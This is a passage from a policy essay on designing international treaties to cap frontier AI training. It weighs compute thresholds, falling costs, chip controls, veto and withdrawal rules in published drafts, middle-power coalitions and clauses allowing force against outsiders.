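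Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, used alone, had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Since June, the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which would probably cover more of its own models. A treaty with the lower threshold would also require monitoring far smaller clusters, in more countries.

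### How fast could the cost fall?

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

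Roodman and Bye, in work published with Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of running AI models has fallen 13-fold a year. If the cost of training fell as fast, a dangerous capability that costs $1 billion to build today would cost about $77 million after one year and $6 million after two, but there are good reasons to doubt that it will.

Companies often train a small model to imitate a large one, which makes answers cheaper but doesn't make the large model cheaper to build. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in running costs to this practice and estimates that core training methods improve by only about 30% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together, these gains would cut training costs about 1.94-fold a year (1.30 × 1.49).

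There are also much higher estimates. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, looks at how quickly developers need less computing power to match an earlier model. One commenter thought that a 16- to 26-fold fall each year seemed reasonable, if slightly high. The table uses 20-fold for this estimate:

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
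|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | Catching up with an earlier model | $50 million | $2.5 million | $0.1 million |
| 13-fold | Running models, on average | $77 million | $6 million | $0.5 million |
| 4.7-fold | Running models, two years after the first to reach a score | $213 million | $45 million | $10 million |
| 1.94-fold | Core training methods and cheaper chips | $515 million | $266 million | $137 million |

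At the slowest rate, the cost of the capability takes almost four years to fall to $77 million, compared with one year at the 13-fold rate. The slowest rate is probably too low for a state that can start from a strong downloaded model. The fastest rate comes from data that exclude proprietary models, because outsiders have no good estimates of the computing power used to train them.

Even the running-cost figure is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a five- to tenfold fall each year, but *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted market prices roughly halved each year. It also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models use more computation per task.

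If governments were willing to spend up to 0.1% of their country's annual output on the project, then by a rough count about 20 countries could afford $1 billion, about 80 could afford $77 million and about 150 could afford $6 million. Many of them would still lack the engineers or the chips.

Falling costs would not let these countries overtake the leaders. Epoch estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year, so a leader that spends $1 billion on a run today would spend about $12 billion in two years. The full cost of competing is larger. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You 2026) puts the company's computing spending at nearly $10 billion in a single quarter.

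A lagging state may therefore be able to build models that were at the frontier two years earlier, even if it never reaches the frontier itself. Whether that is dangerous depends on the type of harm. A model that can help design a pathogen remains just as useful for that purpose after better models appear. Loss of control is harder to judge, because stronger systems elsewhere might contain an older one that escaped, or might be the greater danger themselves.

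### The case that chips keep the circle small

Cheaper training still requires chips, and China, the second AI power, struggles to make enough of them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable fast memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its lead in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two leads, Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026 and still about 100 times as much in 2028.

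The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American export controls, calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. If China cannot close the gap, Russia, India and Iran are very unlikely to do so on their own. As long as the chips remain scarce, an agreement among the United States, China and the few places that make chips and chip-making machines could therefore cover almost everyone whose participation matters.

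This argument is strongest if a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ operations. Total output matters less if 10²⁶ is enough, because Horinger could already finish such a run in about five weeks, at least on paper. Chinese chips have worse software, which makes training on them slower and more expensive, but the delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. Better training methods would also gradually reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so more states could assemble a large enough cluster.

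Smuggling also spreads chips to other states. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of them to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At the prices above, that would buy 75,000 to 100,000 H100s, about as much computing power as Horinger has, though probably spread among many buyers. The leading country can also increase the number of states an agreement must include by allowing chip exports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes Nvidia preparing to export its more advanced H200 chip to China. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

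### When a lagging state's signature starts to matter

A state's signature can therefore matter for reasons unrelated to its own models:

| Role | Examples | When its refusal would do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trains frontier models | United States, China | Now |
| Makes essential chips, memory or machines | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Now |
| Hosts large data centres or lets chips through | United Arab Emirates, Malaysia | Now, or once the sites open |
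| Has skilled developers but few chips | Russia, India, Britain, France, Israel | In about one to four years, if costs fall at the rates above |
| Has neither | Most UN members | Much later, if ever |

States can move between these rows quickly. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, several times the size of today's largest sites. Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. A country in the last row could therefore become important within about two years by offering land and electricity to a company trying to escape rules elsewhere. The country would need someone to sell it chips, which makes the chip-makers' signatures even more important.

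Timing also affects bargaining. In a consensus forum, every member has the same veto from the first day, although for now an agreement could do without most of them. A state in the fourth row has little real leverage today but gains more each year, so if it expects to become a builder, it has a reason to wait and ask for more later. The founders have a reason to settle early, while the state's refusal would do them little harm and it has no expensive programme to defend. They could offer it money, access to models or a share in the benefits.

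## Which forum design would hold up best for catastrophic AI risk?

An agreement that the United States and China make first and then open to others would probably withstand blocking by lagging states better than a forum open to everyone from the start. But it can't exist if either country refuses, and Washington currently rejects international limits on AI. Supporters of a treaty have published several drafts with very different rules about who decides, and some of these rules would make blocking easier than the drafters seem to have intended.

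### Vetoes in the published drafts

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote one of the earliest drafts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Members would promise not to develop AI systems using more computing power than a "moratorium threshold", and would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Supporters of such a treaty disagree about where the rules should start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews proposals that begin regulating anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range, so governments would have a lot to argue about under any decision rule.

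A draft treaty that accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create a worldwide agency. Under Article III, every member has one vote in a yearly conference. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council sit on a 15-member executive council with ten states elected by the conference. The council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus on matters of substance, then decides by simple majority. No state has a veto, so the United States and China could both vote against a change and still lose.

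*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) keeps much of that text but changes who decides. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), could halt the development of superintelligence for decades. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that many existing models exceeded in training. Its executive council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" limited to them. The council acts only when both agree, and either can veto decisions by the agreement's technical staff. Once both accept an amendment, it binds every other member. Other members may suggest amendments, but the council can ignore them.

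Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement can respond faster when fewer states have to approve a change. Suppose the limits need updating once a year, every council member must agree, and each independently has a 1% chance of blocking an update. A council of two would then pass all of the first ten updates 82% of the time, but a council of 15 would do so only 22% of the time. Missed updates would matter because the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, a cap kept at 10²⁴ operations would after three years allow models as capable as those that take 27 times as much computation today. Their draft also restricts research into better training methods, which should slow this down. Still, a state could make the treaty much less effective without leaving it by vetoing every update.

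Consensus between two governments works especially badly when one accuses the other of cheating. Under the draft, both must approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspicious site, so the United States could block a search in Texas and China could block one in Guizhou. Each would still have its own intelligence services, so a refusal would look suspicious, but it would keep the inspectors out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. With a council of two, that rule would let each government demand searches of the other, up to the draft's limit of 20 a year.

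*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a "conditional" treaty, under which developers could train models above a threshold only if government AI safety institutes were convinced the risk was acceptable. The institutes, not diplomats, would set and revise the threshold. The United States and China would have to be members, but the proposal has no rule for resolving disagreements among the institutes. If they all had to agree, each could block a decision. According to the paper, an institute may also get full access only to models developed in its own country, so in practice the American institute would judge American models. A leading state could thus keep most of its control without a formal veto.

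*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that the 32 NATO members and China sign a five-year cap on training. During that time, a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the cap, which all the signatories must accept. If they cannot agree, they may extend the cap by two years or let it end. A state that dislikes the limits can therefore end them by refusing both the conditions and an extension, whereas in a treaty without an end date, a veto lets a state that likes the limits preserve them. The paper suggests that a chosen subset of the signatories could decide instead. If the subset were the United States and China, the plan would come close to Scher and colleagues' council.

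| Draft | Who could stop a change to the limits | How long it lasts | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide agency (2025) | Eight of 15 council members, if all vote | No end date | 12 months |
| US–China council (November 2025) | The United States or China | No end date | 12 months |
| Conditional treaty (March 2025) | No rule; safety institutes set them | No rule | No rule |
| NATO members and China (July 2026) | Any signatory, or a chosen subset | Five years, perhaps seven | 4 months |

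The last three drafts also leave out an entry-into-force threshold. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The United States had about three-quarters of the known computing power in large AI clusters in 2025, and China had about 15%. A two-thirds rule based on computing power would therefore let the United States hold up the treaty alone, while the treaty could take effect without China. A 90% rule would make both countries necessary, but their combined share is only about 90%, so a small error in the estimate could make the treaty wait for a third country. It would be simpler to name the two states, as the partial test ban named its three founders.

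### What members do when an outsider catches up

The drafts respond in opposite ways to a state that stays out and becomes dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* would let members leave quickly. Its example is an outsider that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could withdraw on four months' notice and still stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, the proposed treaty would have no withdrawal clause.

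Scher and colleagues would make the agreement hard to leave and act against states outside it. They would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, the same period as in the earlier *Article XV* of *If Anyone Builds It*. A departing state would give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable during that year, and could still be a target of force afterwards. They think an American and Chinese halt without worldwide enforcement would last until the next-closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

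Both answers have drawbacks. With four months' notice, each member knows that the others could soon be racing again, which weakens its reason to hold back. Under the 12-month rule, a member could be giving up its chips while an outsider built a dangerous model that the other members had failed to stop. A determined government might also ignore the rule. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

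MIRI argues that the treaty could work without universal membership because so few places make advanced chips. Outsiders could not buy the chips or the machines that make them, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or work on banned research abroad, and could refuse to import AI services from outsiders. States that joined would get supervised use of the members' computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help. MIRI admits that outsiders could still host members' secret projects and attract researchers. It also expects small countries to hesitate, because monitoring outsiders costs them more relative to their economies.

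Chip controls would have to start before an outsider became a threat, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day at the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume.

### Starting without either superpower

Middle powers, countries with influence but no lead in AI, could also go first. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that these countries cannot achieve complete independence in AI but can gain influence through partnerships that combine their different strengths.

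Some advocates want middle powers to sign a binding treaty against superintelligence that would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The United States has about a quarter of world output and China about a sixth, so neither could block the treaty by staying out. The population condition is harder to meet, because it requires more than 1.6 billion people, and the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have fewer than 800 million. The founders would therefore need India or a group of large developing countries, which might ask for a lot in return.

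Once in force, the treaty would restrict trade with outsiders in AI hardware, software and services, and members would raise the penalties together as an outsider's research became more dangerous. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan took part, they could put pressure on American companies, which need their machines, memory and factories. But all four rely on the United States for their defence. Washington could press them one at a time, as it pressed supporters of the shipping agency's carbon plan in 2025. The treaty could punish members that gave in, but heavy penalties for leaving would discourage states from joining.

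### Five designs and four difficult cases

No government has tried any of these designs on frontier AI, so every entry in this table is an inference from earlier agreements on arms, trade and the environment:

| Design | A laggard trades its objection for something unrelated | A laggard wants room to catch up | The leader refuses | An outsider becomes capable after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
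| Consensus of all states | The others pay or the talks stall | Talks stall | Talks stall | Probably no treaty to apply |
| All states, with a voting fallback | Text passes | Text passes, laggard stays out | Text passes with little effect | Members can tighten limits, but only on themselves |
| Majority conference of willing states | Text passes | Text passes, laggard stays out | Text passes with little effect | No hold over the outsider |
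| US–China agreement opened to others | Holds, except against chip-making states | Mostly holds while chips are scarce | No agreement | Holds if chip controls began early |
| Small group with a ratification threshold and measures against non-members | Holds if the treaty can do without the laggard | Holds if the laggard's motive is economic | Probably too weak | Holds if members control the chips and joining pays |

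A state that objects in order to win something unrelated, such as relief from sanctions, has the most leverage under universal consensus, because the others must grant its demand or lose the text. Russia held up two weapons meetings in November 2026 over the EU's speaking time. Where states can vote, a lone objection gives very little leverage. In the two small-group designs, the state has no say over the text.

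But a treaty that depends on a particular state can give that state a veto again. A US–China agreement would need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to withhold chips and chipmaking machines from outsiders, so each could demand something unrelated in return for joining. Including them as founders would settle those demands before the limits depended on them. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, so it could join in a similar way.

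A government that hopes to catch up is harder to win over. Under consensus, it can stop the talks before anyone drafts a text, as Pakistan did with the proposed ban on making bomb material. If the forum votes instead, the government can lose the vote and refuse to join, as India did with the nuclear test ban. Money and ten extra years to comply persuaded China and India to join the Montreal Protocol, but the founders of an AI treaty couldn't offer extra years, because a country free to exceed the cap for a decade could build what the cap forbids. They could offer money and supervised access to computing power, which might satisfy a state that wants AI for its economy but probably not one that fears a rival's army.

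The level of the cap also affects how a laggard sees it. Scher and colleagues propose the same cap for every country, set below today's frontier, so a country that is behind could still reach it. But their draft lets countries keep running models they trained before the agreement, and in mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the cap. A laggard could complain, as India did about nuclear weapons, that the rule protects those who got there first. The founders could answer that developers have published the weights of many of these models, so anyone can run them.

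If the leading AI state refuses to agree, neither a universal consensus forum nor a US–China forum can produce an agreement. The other three designs can still produce a treaty, but it would resemble the nuclear weapons ban, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Trade measures would be the only real pressure on the leading state, and a middle-power group may be too vulnerable to American retaliation to use them.

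A change of mind in Washington would therefore matter more than the choice of forum. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is true, but a government that thinks the danger is small or manageable will not feel bound by it. MIRI expects that an alarming crisis, a near miss or strong public pressure might change leaders' minds quickly.

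The two governments can take smaller steps in the meantime. Scher and colleagues' staged plan begins with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of large training runs. Washington and Beijing set up a channel for serious incidents in September 2026, a modest start on the secure channels.

An outsider that becomes capable after three years would test whether a treaty can adapt. Under universal consensus there would probably be no treaty, and if one existed, any member could veto tighter limits. A voting fallback lets members tighten the limits on themselves, but that would not stop the outsider and might make members want to leave. A treaty among willing states has the same problem.

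The two designs with measures against non-members could do better, as long as the members included the chip-making states and cut off supplies to non-members from the beginning. But a state on its way to becoming capable would still gain by waiting to join. The founders could reduce that gain by publishing the terms of entry in advance and giving early joiners more computing time or a better chance of a council seat. They would have to keep to those terms when a capable latecomer demanded more, which would be difficult if the latecomer was close to building something dangerous.

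If these inferences are right, the strongest design combines the last two rows of the table. The United States, China and the chip-making states would negotiate the text, and it would enter into force once the states whose participation is essential had ratified it. Standing benefits and trade measures would give other states reasons to join. Like every other design, this one fails if the leading AI state refuses to take part.

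### The objection that most of the world has no say

About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. Their governments would have little control over the rules under Scher and colleagues' draft, even at home. A training run above 10²² operations, which a well-funded university's cluster could finish in about a week, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, so either inspector could block a run at a French university. The technical staff could grant exemptions for uses such as medicine, but the American and Chinese governments could veto those too.

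The draft partly makes up for this. The council may invite other members to its discussions and show them sensitive information, and every member may attend a review conference every three years. Council members also pay the regular budget, but none of these provisions gives governments outside the council a vote.

The founders could give other members real power over some decisions without giving each of them a veto. For example, the United States and China could keep control of the training limits, while a conference of all members decided by two-thirds vote how to share computing time and whom to appoint as inspectors. Members could also borrow the Montreal Protocol's rule that certain changes need a majority of each of two groups. Here the groups would be the states that build frontier AI and all the others. With only the United States and China in the first group, a majority would require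 both, so each would keep a veto. The others could block a change only if about half of them opposed it, so no single laggard would have a veto.

Outside members would be most useful in judging violations. Under the draft, the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. Excluding the accused from the decision, as European governments did with Yugoslavia in 1992, would not work in a council of two because only the accuser would remain. With five elected members, the council could judge a case without either superpower controlling the outcome. Both might dislike that, but it would protect each from a false accusation by the other.

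Sharing benefits through supervised clusters would reduce the risk of helping a laggard catch up, because the founders could see what each user runs and stop it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites research that found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. It is unclear how far that finding applies to security treaties, because a government may value a weapon more than the trade it would lose.

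### Force against outsiders

The most alarming clause in Scher and colleagues' draft allows members to take "Protective Actions" against any state that is trying to build superintelligence, including states that never signed. Members would normally start with sanctions and visa bans, but could go on to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. They would also promise not to treat a measured strike as aggression or to retaliate for it.

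A promise among members cannot take away an outsider's rights. The UN Charter, which overrides other treaties, permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments deny that this covers a danger that is still developing. The draft's safeguards are also weak because the council that is supposed to review each strike decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto any finding that its own strike was unjustified.

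Scher and colleagues answer that states will act against such a threat whatever a treaty says, and that written conditions would make force more predictable and less open to abuse. Their draft requires a state that strikes to explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and forbids it to use the strike as an excuse to seize territory or change a government. These limits are sensible if governments are going to use force anyway. But the draft cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, and the wider conflict with Iran shows the harm force can do to diplomacy, since it helped cause the 2026 nuclear review conference to fail. Lagging states would also have good reason to fear a treaty that let its founders bomb them, and might seek chips in secret or ask a stronger state for protection.

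A treaty could exclude the use of force and rely on chip controls and trade measures. It would be easier to join and to defend in public, but weaker against a government that already had the chips. Whether to include force depends mostly on how dangerous one uncontrolled project would be. Someone who thinks such a project would probably kill everyone will accept a clause allowing force, but someone who puts the risk at a few percent has reason to think the clause is more dangerous than the project.

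### Keeping a role for the United Nations

A deal among a few states would lack the UN's authority, and governments left out of it could call it a cartel. The founding states could take the finished text to the General Assembly, as the superpowers did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. A large majority there would show support without giving anyone a veto over the wording. But the founders could lose the vote, or face demands for changes that one of them would not accept.

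Another possibility is a framework convention, a broad treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal to list the planned protocols and their negotiating dates from the start. All states could join the convention, and a smaller group could accept strict limits in a protocol. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has the same structure, and Russia could still hold up a new protocol. Before there was a particular protocol to block, members of an AI convention would need to agree that willing states can start negotiating a protocol and adopt it without the others.

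A universal forum that kept consensus for its main decisions could still vote on procedure, as Ebo and Prizeman suggest, but states might then argue over which questions count as procedural. The Security Council has had this problem since 1945, because its permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions but can veto the decision that a question is procedural. An AI forum should therefore list the procedural questions in its founding rules. These could include the agenda, meeting dates, the choice of chair and the admission of observers. Supporters of a treaty would also want to include the negotiating mandate, since refusing one is the easiest way to stop talks early, but governments that value their veto would resist that most.
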